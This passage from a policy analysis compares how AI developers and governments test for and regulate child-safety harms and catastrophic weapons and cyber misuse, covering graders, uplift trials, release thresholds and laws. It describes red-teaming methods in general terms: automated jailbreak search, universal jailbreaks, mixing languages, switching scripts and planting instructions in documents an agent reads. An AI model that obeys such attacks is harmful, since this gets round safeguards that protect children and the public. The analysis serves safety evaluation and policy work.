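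American testers face more legal risk. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that people who test in good faith will not face prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommended this step. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that the law deters companies from testing because it fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

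The US Justice Department has protected good-faith security researchers since 2022, a precedent Pfefferkorn cites in the same article, according to Newser's summary. An American company can therefore give its cyber testers more legal certainty than its child-safety testers. If it puts both teams under one set of rules, it has to either restrict the cyber work or expose the child-safety staff to prosecution. It could avoid this choice by testing with harmless substitutes for CSAM, as some researchers do, but it would then not observe the failure it most needs to prevent.

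### Recruiting graders

Nobody can afford to have experts read every answer, so testers usually ask a second AI model to grade the first and have people check its work. In the multilingual exercise, people graded the answers too, and their decisions counted wherever they disagreed with the automated grader. The rate of disagreement exceeded 5 percent in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Answers on which people and the automated grader disagreed |
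|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement with the automated grader stayed below 5 percent in Kiswahili but was higher in Japanese, which has far more text online, so a language's rarity doesn't fully explain how well the grader worked. The subject of the prompt also mattered. In every language other than English where the institutes tested jailbreak prompts, those prompts caused the most disagreement. Disagreement also stayed below 5 percent in Cantonese, but the Cantonese set had no jailbreak prompts, and the Canadian team still considered the automated grader the most troublesome part of the exercise. A laboratory that has checked its grader on copyright questions in one language therefore can't assume that the grader will work on weapons questions, even in that language.

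One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Reasonable people could disagree about that case, but it would be dangerous for a grader to accept details about a pathogen because they came with a polite warning.

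Ghosh and colleagues try to reduce such errors by having several models judge each answer together. They tuned the group to avoid passing unsafe answers, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the follow-up to the multilingual exercise, used two automated graders instead of one. Laboratories can use either method for every harm they test, and can give the people who check the results the same training and software across harms.

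The two kinds of testing can share much less of the expert judgement. MLCommons asked a Stanford psychiatry group to examine answers about suicide and self-harm because ordinary graders may miss signs that a psychiatrist would notice. For weapons and advanced cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum wants graders who are both native speakers and experts in the subject, and such people are scarce. For example, grading a Telugu answer about a virus takes someone who can judge both whether the answer makes sense in Telugu and whether the protocol would work, or a Telugu speaker and a virologist working closely together.

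Shared grading also raises the question of who controls the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Singapore ran the models, built the tools and led the overall analysis, and there is no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the evaluation. The criticism may be a little harsh, because the institutes discussed the harm categories and refined the definitions together. But Japan and Australia ran their own tests, which shows that more independence was possible. If a country has no say in choosing the models and measures, the shared programme may never test the harms that country worries about most.

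### Running the model

Running the tests is the easiest stage to share. The same software can send prompts to a model, store the answers and pass them to a grader, whether the prompts concern grooming or malware. Singapore's institute used an open-source program called Moonshot, and MLCommons has a similar one called ModelBench. Laboratories can also share rules on settings and repeated runs. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should examine the model and the finished product separately. If a harmful answer gets through in Korean, the developer needs to know whether the fault lies in the model's training, in a classifier around the model, or in both.

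But testers need to imitate different conversations for different harms. AILuminate 1.0 sends one prompt and grades one answer. Its prompts imitate either a naive user who asks directly or one who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither resembles an expert who keeps changing the attack until it works. In a related study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that automatically searches for better attacks, and in fewer than five steps it raised a prompt's success rate from 8 percent to 78 percent. Tests for catastrophic misuse need this kind of search. A child at risk is more likely to have a long, intimate conversation with a chatbot and use no tricks, so child-safety testers need to simulate many turns of ordinary talk. AILuminate 1.0 included neither kind of test.

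Weak language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. When MLCommons tested models on combinations of pictures and text in English and ten other languages, some open systems gave harmless answers because they had misunderstood the request. Ghosh and colleagues call these systems "safe by accident". If a developer later improves such a model's grasp of the language, its answers may become more reliable but also more dangerous. A team would need both safety and accuracy tests to detect this change and understand its cause, which is a strong practical reason to run the two on the same model in the same language and to record misunderstandings separately from refusals. The institutes in the joint exercise took a step towards this by adding a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither of the usual grades.

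### Measuring uplift with people

Running prompts through a model shows what it will write, but not whether a person could use the output. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week study in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

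The participants attempted five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

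Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), so the models did not measurably improve the main outcome. On cell growth alone, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also generally got further through the work, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

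The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out an important effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, still included the possibility of no effect.

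The trial is still more informative about real uplift than a written test, because it showed where the models' help failed. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants with models rated the models' help lower in the last week than in the second, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. These difficulties had not been apparent from written tests on which models outscore experts. However, the participants used models from mid-2025, and a model that chose the right DNA sequences could produce a very different result.

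A child-safety team can share little of this work beyond the statistics and the ethical review. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign children to a chatbot that might groom them, so child-safety testers have to play the child or study past conversations. An uplift trial is also too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, let alone in every language, so a laboratory might use prompt tests to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to justify another trial.

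### What a clean result proves

Prompt tests are cheap enough to run by the thousand, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 tests and finds no unsafe answer. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

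(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.1 percent

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests. The next table applies the calculation to different numbers of clean tests, including the multilingual exercise's 100 prompts on violent crime and AILuminate's 1,000 prompts for each hazard.

| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unsafe answers per million relevant conversations at that rate |
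|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |

A chatbot that has a million conversations a month with children in distress could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still give up to 1,000 unsafe answers a month. The true number may be far lower. After release, the developer can estimate it by checking a sample of real conversations, and can correct what goes wrong. For a harm this common, the test before release gives a first estimate that later evidence can improve.

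A developer can't wait for such evidence about a biological weapon. One attacker who tries 1,000 prompts on a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that attackers' prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers look for prompts that testers missed. The difficulties of Hong's participants suggest that a single harmful answer would seldom be enough to build a weapon. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it to get all the answers the model is able to give. For catastrophic misuse, 3,000 clean tests are therefore weak evidence of safety, and a week's work by a few skilled attackers may reveal more.

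The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of the unsafe answers, the upper bound after 3,000 clean tests doubles to 0.2 percent. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, it produces about 30 false alarms, and people have to check every one before calling the result clean. Repeating a prompt ten times or translating it into ten languages doesn't give ten independent tests, because a model that refuses the request in French will probably refuse it in English.

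### Reporting the results

AILuminate gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent model gives unsafe answers to no more than 0.1 percent of the prompts, a standard that no system met when MLCommons released version 1.0. The other grades compare the model with a reference based on the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model is Very Good, for example, if its failure rate is at most half that of the reference.

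The overall grade combines all twelve hazards, with 1,000 prompts for each. A model that gave 11 unsafe answers to the 12,000 prompts would have a failure rate of 0.09 percent and earn an Excellent. If all 11 concerned weapons, its failure rate for that hazard would be 1.1 percent. The overall grade would be the same if all 11 libeled living people instead, because every unsafe answer counts equally.

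MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would reveal the difference. Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy or release a system. It may suit a buyer comparing customer-service chatbots. Anyone responsible for child safety or weapons should look at the separate hazard grades, though these also have weaknesses. The benchmark counts an unsafe answer under the hazard the prompt was about, even when the answer is dangerous in another way. The automated grader's errors are also large enough that more than one grade can be plausible for a model.

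Averages can mislead in the multilingual exercise too. People judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, and English generally did better than other languages. On privacy, however, it did worse, trailing the best language by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other. A government that saw only the averages would probably have focused on the wrong languages for privacy.

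Counts of harmful outputs can mislead as much as averages. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child abuse, warns in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that a company may find more harmful outputs simply because it has tested more widely or improved its detection. If a regulator ranks companies by the number of failures they report, the ones that test most thoroughly will rank worst. The same is true of jailbreaks for weapons, so one rule could cover both by requiring companies to report how many tests they ran, what kind of user the testers simulated, and how much effort they put into the attack. For weapons, the detailed results would still have to stay secret.

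### Testing for weapons in more languages

The present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas overlap most clearly in the Frontier Model Forum's brief of 7 July 2026. The brief builds on the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, whose signatories recognised a need for stronger multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultures. People usually discuss such tests as a matter of fair access. The Forum applies them to weapons and cyberattacks, because attackers don't work only in English and can switch to whichever language has the weakest safeguards.

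The Forum finds that existing multilingual benchmarks concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, while tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks are mostly in English. English-only tests can underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge appears mainly in other languages. To measure uplift in Korean, testers would need to know what someone could find by searching in Korean without a model. Uplift also depends on local conditions. An answer that adds little danger in a country with strict controls on biological materials may be a real help to an attacker in a country without them.

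The brief lists several ways to hide a request from safeguards, such as mixing languages in one sentence, writing a language in another alphabet, or planting foreign-language instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. Child-safety testers could try the same tricks, and a laboratory could keep one shared collection for both teams. However, the brief reports no measurement of biological or cyber uplift in any language, and the Forum's evidence that protection weakens outside English comes mostly from tests of other harms, including the Singapore-led exercise. The brief is an industry body's plan, and nobody has yet shown that its members can carry it out.

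One obstacle is the number of tests. The Forum opposes a single score and wants results reported separately by language, type of harm and method of attack. That is sensible, but a laboratory that wanted 3,000 tests for each of twelve hazards in ten languages would need 360,000, even with only one method of attack. The Forum therefore suggests testing the most important languages in full, giving others basic coverage and setting a minimum level of safety for the rest. It recommends broader coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customer speaks. A laboratory that plans its child-safety tests around the languages children use most would cover most of the children at risk, but an attacker who saw the list could start with the languages missing from it.

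## Setting thresholds and deciding on release

Someone has to decide which test results are good enough to release a model. Developers use one rule for weapons and another for child safety. A single process can apply both rules, but a bad weapons result may stop a release, while a bad child safety result may lead only to a change in the model's instructions.

### Two decision rules

A capability threshold takes effect before any harm occurs. If C is the measured ability and T is the threshold, the rule is:

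release only if C < T, or if the required protections are in place

A rate target accepts that the model will sometimes fail. The developer measures the share of unsafe answers, releases the model if that share is low enough and tries to lower it afterwards. If r is the failure rate and N is the number of relevant conversations, the rule and its consequence are:

release only if r ≤ r_max

expected failures = r × N

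Developers use thresholds for weapons because they can't wait for an attack to show that a model is dangerous. With thresholds, they also don't have to estimate how likely an attack is, which nobody knows.

A capability threshold would be of little use for harmful conversations with children. Every capable chatbot can say the wrong thing to a distressed teenager, so all of them would exceed it. Models differ in how often they do this, and these failures are common enough to count and correct.

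A developer that demanded proof of a zero failure rate could never release anything, because no number of clean tests can provide it. Releasing a model therefore means tolerating some risk of a failure that hurts a child, which sounds wrong and isn't how companies describe their policy.

Developers keep the release rules for present harms and catastrophic risks separate because a threshold for harmful conversations would be impractical. They would have to withhold every chatbot or set the threshold so high that ordinary harm never reached it. Image generators with open weights are an exception. A developer can't correct copies of the weights after publishing them, so it makes sense to withhold them if the model can produce abuse imagery.

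Setting a target rate for dangerous answers about weapons would mean waiting for such answers to occur and then reducing their number. The company could also meet the target just by gaining customers. Suppose a model gives ten dangerous answers in a million conversations, a rate of 0.001 percent. If the number of harmless conversations doubles, the rate falls by about half, but the attackers still have all ten answers.

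Growth can make a rate misleading for child safety too. If the failure rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent while relevant conversations rise from one million to three million a month, unsafe answers increase from 1,000 to 1,500. An average across languages can also hide high failure rates in some of them. If 90 percent of conversations are in English, with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and the rest are in languages where the rate is 1 percent, the average is 0.19 percent. The model would meet a target of 0.2 percent even though the failure rate in a tenth of its conversations is five times the target. A useful target therefore needs a limit for each language and a published count of failures.

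### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 15 April 2025) deals with new AI abilities that could cause severe harm. It covers three areas, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at the High level could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones.

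Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its equivalent more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

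| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | No threshold of their own; the company tests and restricts cyber abilities separately |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Planned protections, such as classifiers and access controls, and a published account of the remaining risk |
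| Who decides | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve |
| Other harms | Separate rules, such as limits on political campaigning | The Usage Policy and research on effects on society |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI divides the decision between its group and management. At both companies, the people responsible for the business also make the final decisions on catastrophic risk.

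The companies deliberately keep most present harms out of these frameworks. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, though it says other risks matter too. Its policy has no cyber threshold, which shows that companies disagree even about how to handle catastrophic misuse.

Removing a harm from a framework can also remove the thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to track persuasion, the ability to change what people believe and do, but OpenAI removed it in version 2 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unpersuasive. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects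 of persuasion but thinks OpenAI still has to deal with its own part. The old framework had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Without such a level, no test result for persuasion automatically requires new safeguards.

### How firm a threshold is

A threshold protects people only if the company acts when a model reaches it. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

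Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A later update clarifies that it may also pause whenever it sees fit.

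In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, someone at Anthropic expects some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". The post adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar promises. That is true, but it means outsiders had less protection than they may have thought. The argument about competitors has some force, but if every company uses it, none of them will stop.

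Anthropic also admits that it cannot say in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but the same executives judge the danger, the protections and the benefits.

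OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online essay, points out that the company does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, the company can call almost any safeguard sufficient. The essay also says that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level, a gap that became important in 2026.

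### One system card: Claude Opus 5.5

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers both weapons and child safety. Its executive summary gives the results under the Responsible Scaling Policy first, then those of the cyber tests, and then those on child safety and mental health, along with other everyday uses.

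The biology results show how much judgement a threshold involves. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had placed above the threshold as a precaution. When the company released a related model, Fable 5.1, it said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had crossed. It therefore responds to uncertainty by adding protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time.

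On its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its models, Anthropic (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 is still below the threshold for new weapons. In outside tests, experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made mistakes that users without the right expertise missed. These are sensible reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist, but they don't provide a score that another laboratory could check.

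Anthropic still restricted the model's help with research biology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model also below the higher threshold, has lighter restrictions because it is much less capable in this area than Opus 5.5. The threshold alone therefore does not determine the safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi makes a related complaint about an earlier release. He asks why Fable 5, which shares a model with Mythos 5, needed stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5.

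Anthropic mainly compares Opus 5.5's child-safety results with those of its predecessor, Opus 5. In the card, it describes the two models' performance on child safety and mental health as comparable. According to the Transparency Hub, when users made risky requests related to eating disorders, such as for a dangerously low calorie target, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response 95.64 percent of the time through the API, the service developers use to build Claude into their own products. The rate for Opus 5 was 96.89 percent.

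Anthropic describes the newer score as slightly lower, but the failure rate rose from 3.11 to 4.36 percent, an increase of about two fifths. On claude.ai, the company's own chatbot site, the difference was within the margin of error. A failed test does not mean that a person was harmed, and in longer conversations Opus 5.5 was warmer and less likely to give users numbers they might turn into targets. But Anthropic's summary gives no failure rate that would have stopped the release. It does give a reference point for the automation of AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on an internal engineering test, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85 percent.

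Opus 5.5 was also more likely than Opus 5 to judge a user's body from a photograph, for example by commenting on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. On claude.ai, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, reduced this problem. A teenager who uses another company's app built on the same model does not have that protection unless the app's developer adds similar instructions.

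The Transparency Hub's summary of Opus 5.5 has no results by language. A government could not use it to find out how the model treats a distressed child in Bengali or whether its weapons safeguards hold in Swahili. The summary is a selection from a longer card, but many buyers and officials will read only the summary.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases based on the risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive also approve each Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve it too. The policy gives nobody a comparable duty to stop a release over child safety, because it leaves such harms to other rules.

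Outside organisations, including METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before it came out, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important details, or when the trust asks for a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

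### Releasing a model without its most dangerous features

A developer can now release a model while restricting some of its uses. Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access. It calls the current limits a temporarily wider safety margin, which it will keep while it tries to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

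OpenAI faced a harder version of the same choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. It linked this to the break-in at Hugging Face and said that both had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

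OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Two days later it began a limited release, AFP reported. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Reaching the highest level changed the terms of release but did not prevent it. This may be reasonable if the limits hold, because security teams need good tools. But safety then depends heavily on those limits, since the model still has the dangerous ability and a successful jailbreak could unlock it.

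The safeguards that a threshold triggers have their own error rate. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent, because too many were harmless, but kept its limits on sensitive work in virology and toxicology. So even for weapons, someone has to decide how many innocent users a company may turn away to stop one attacker. Child-safety filters require the same kind of decision.

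### Comparing the harms on one scale

A board that has money for only one safeguard may want to compare the harms directly. The usual method is expected harm, which multiplies the size of each harm by its probability. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model causes 10,000 moderate harms a year and also creates a small yearly probability p of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths a year is:

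p × 1,000,000

The board also has to decide how many moderate harms are as bad as one death. If it chooses 100, the 10,000 moderate harms count as much as 100 deaths.

| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Moderate harms, counted as deaths | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | Moderate harms, 100 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | Moderate harms, 10 times |
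| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | The attack, 10 times |

The two harms are equal when p is 1 in 10,000. In general, with H moderate harms, k of them counting as one death, and D deaths in an attack, they are equal at:

p* = H / (k × D)

p* rises to 1 in 1,000 if the board decides that 10 moderate harms equal a death, and falls to 1 in 100,000 if it decides that 1,000 do. Two boards that agree on every fact could therefore rank the harms differently.

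The calculation helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who wants to put weapons first has to believe that p is above a certain value, and can explain why. The calculation also helps a board compare safeguards, which matters more than comparing totals. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, so the attack is by far the larger expected harm. Halving the moderate harms would still save the equivalent of 50 deaths a year, as much as cutting the probability of an attack by 5 percent. If halving the moderate harms is inexpensive and nobody knows how to make an attack less likely, the board should fund the work on moderate harms. If p is 1 in a million, eliminating the risk of an attack would do only as much good as preventing 100 of the 10,000 moderate harms.

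But nobody can observe p. Five years without an attack would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 45 percent. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 this way would take almost 3,000 years without an attack. Tests of a model's ability give better evidence, but not enough to settle the ranking. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the high end of the confidence interval for the effect of AI was about 11 times the low end. Uplift is only one of several factors that determine p, and a change of that size is enough to reverse the order in the table.

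A company that wants to release a model can therefore choose a low probability, a campaigner can choose a high one, and neither can prove the other wrong. The moderate harms are much harder to dispute because they happen 10,000 times a year. A million deaths in one attack also count the same in an expected-harm calculation as a million spread over many years, although a single attack could overwhelm hospitals and governments. A board can use the calculation to test its priorities but would be unwise to base a release decision on the result alone.

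Each of the two decision rules avoids the need for one of the missing numbers. With a threshold, a developer can act without knowing p, though whoever sets the level has made a rough guess at p. With a rate target, the developer doesn't need to say how many injured children equal one death.

### One release board or separate vetoes

A board that sees all the results can apply both rules without adding the harms together. It would refuse a model that crosses a weapons threshold without the required protections, or one that fails to protect children too often. The main argument for such a board is that all the safeguards go into the same product and compete for the same engineers. A weapons team that looks only at attacks has little reason to notice how many students its filter blocks. A child-safety team may not know that the engineers it needs are all working on cyber classifiers. A single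 board also makes it clear who was responsible for releasing a bad model.

A board that compares each model only with the last can easily miss small declines. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in some tests on illegal drugs, and it also did worse on surveillance and influence operations. None of these results alone seems serious enough to stop a release. But if a failure rate rose by a tenth with each model, it would nearly double after seven releases, and no single increase would look alarming. A fixed maximum failure rate would prevent this.

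Separate vetoes let the head of child safety and the head of weapons testing each stop a release without persuading colleagues who care more about another harm. Evidence that a chatbot is harming teenagers can then block a release whatever the estimate of p. But separate vetoes also delay safe models. If five people hold vetoes and each wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, independently of the others, 41 percent of safe models will be held up. If only one of the five understands weapons, the other four vetoes add to this delay without catching more mistakes about weapons.

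A single board is probably failing if it shows some of these signs:

- No result on child safety has ever delayed a release, and no member can name one that would.
- The same weakness returns in model after model, with another temporary repair each time.
- The board changes a weapons threshold shortly before a model that might cross it is due.

Anthropic's records show a mild case of the recurring weakness. Anthropic released Fable 5 although its answers about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways and parts of its child-safety performance needed improvement. It addressed most of this through the system prompt on claude.ai and said it was working on the problems in training for later models. Fable 5.1, the next model, did about as well overall on suicide and self-harm. It was better at asking users directly about suicidal thoughts, but sometimes implied that self-harm brings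 relief. Anthropic changed the prompt again before launch, which only partly solved the problem. Two releases are too few to prove neglect, and the model improved in places, but a firm target for the failure rate would have required a measured fall in failures.

Separate vetoes have different warning signs. Executives may repeatedly overrule the same veto holder, which leaves that person with no real veto. A veto holder may block models without saying what result would be acceptable. Models may be released with problems that nobody is responsible for, such as safeguards that work poorly in Javanese.

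A company could combine the two arrangements by giving one board the general decision and letting the head of child safety veto a release only when failures exceed a published rate in any language the product supports. Executives would find it hard to overrule this veto quietly, and the head of child safety could not use it to block a model over a vague worry. The head of weapons testing could have a similar veto over any model that crosses a threshold before its protections have passed their tests.

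## Writing the laws and collecting incident reports

A company that grants a veto can also withdraw it, so governments that want lasting duties have to write them into law. A government can cover present harms and catastrophic misuse in one broad statute or in separate ones. The European Union has mostly used one broad statute, while the United States has mostly used separate ones.

### The European Union's broad statute

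The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, sets strict conditions for high-risk uses, and has further rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The same law therefore covers both present harms and catastrophic misuse, but mostly in different parts.

The first bans took effect in February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists eight, many of them aimed at surveillance, such as detecting people's emotions at work. One protects children by prohibiting toys and other systems that exploit a user's age to encourage harmful behaviour. None dealt with abuse imagery.

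The EU filled that gap with a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. Nobody may market or use an AI system in the EU that generates CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban affects ordinary image generators as well as "nudification" apps, because providers need adequate technical safeguards against such material before marketing a system, as TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* explains.

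No safeguard stops every attempt, so someone has to decide how often an ordinary image generator's safeguards may fail before they are no longer "adequate" and it counts as a banned system. For general-purpose products, enforcers will probably have to judge failure rates, even though the ban looks like a fixed threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published draft guidelines on the bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

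National authorities do most of the enforcement, alongside the Commission's AI Office. People can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission also had to use a second law, the Digital Services Act, to reach the companies that distribute nudification apps. On the day the ban began, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

Lawmakers added the ban through the "omnibus", a package meant to simplify the AI Act for companies. This supports Tokson, Arbel and Lin's argument that amending an existing law is easier than writing a new one. But the same package postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Legislators can quickly add a protection to a broad statute, but they can also trade away another in exchange.

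The EU's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so they mainly address present harms. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon falls under the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers have to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. The two sets of rules are separate parts of one statute, and a company that complies with one part may still break another.

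### California's narrow statutes

California first considered Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required leading developers to get yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which has neither requirement, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

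SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
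- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes child sexual abuse. An image generator could produce abuse images of thousands of children without doing anything on the list. The definition also seems to exclude much of the cyber misuse that worries governments. If a criminal directed every step of an attack on a power grid and a model wrote the exploits, the attack would have human oversight, however much damage it did.

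For biological weapons, the definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which amounts to a test of uplift. It is stricter than it first looks because the other source can't be another foundation model. A company therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must list the languages the model supports, but the law does not require them to test its safeguards in each one.

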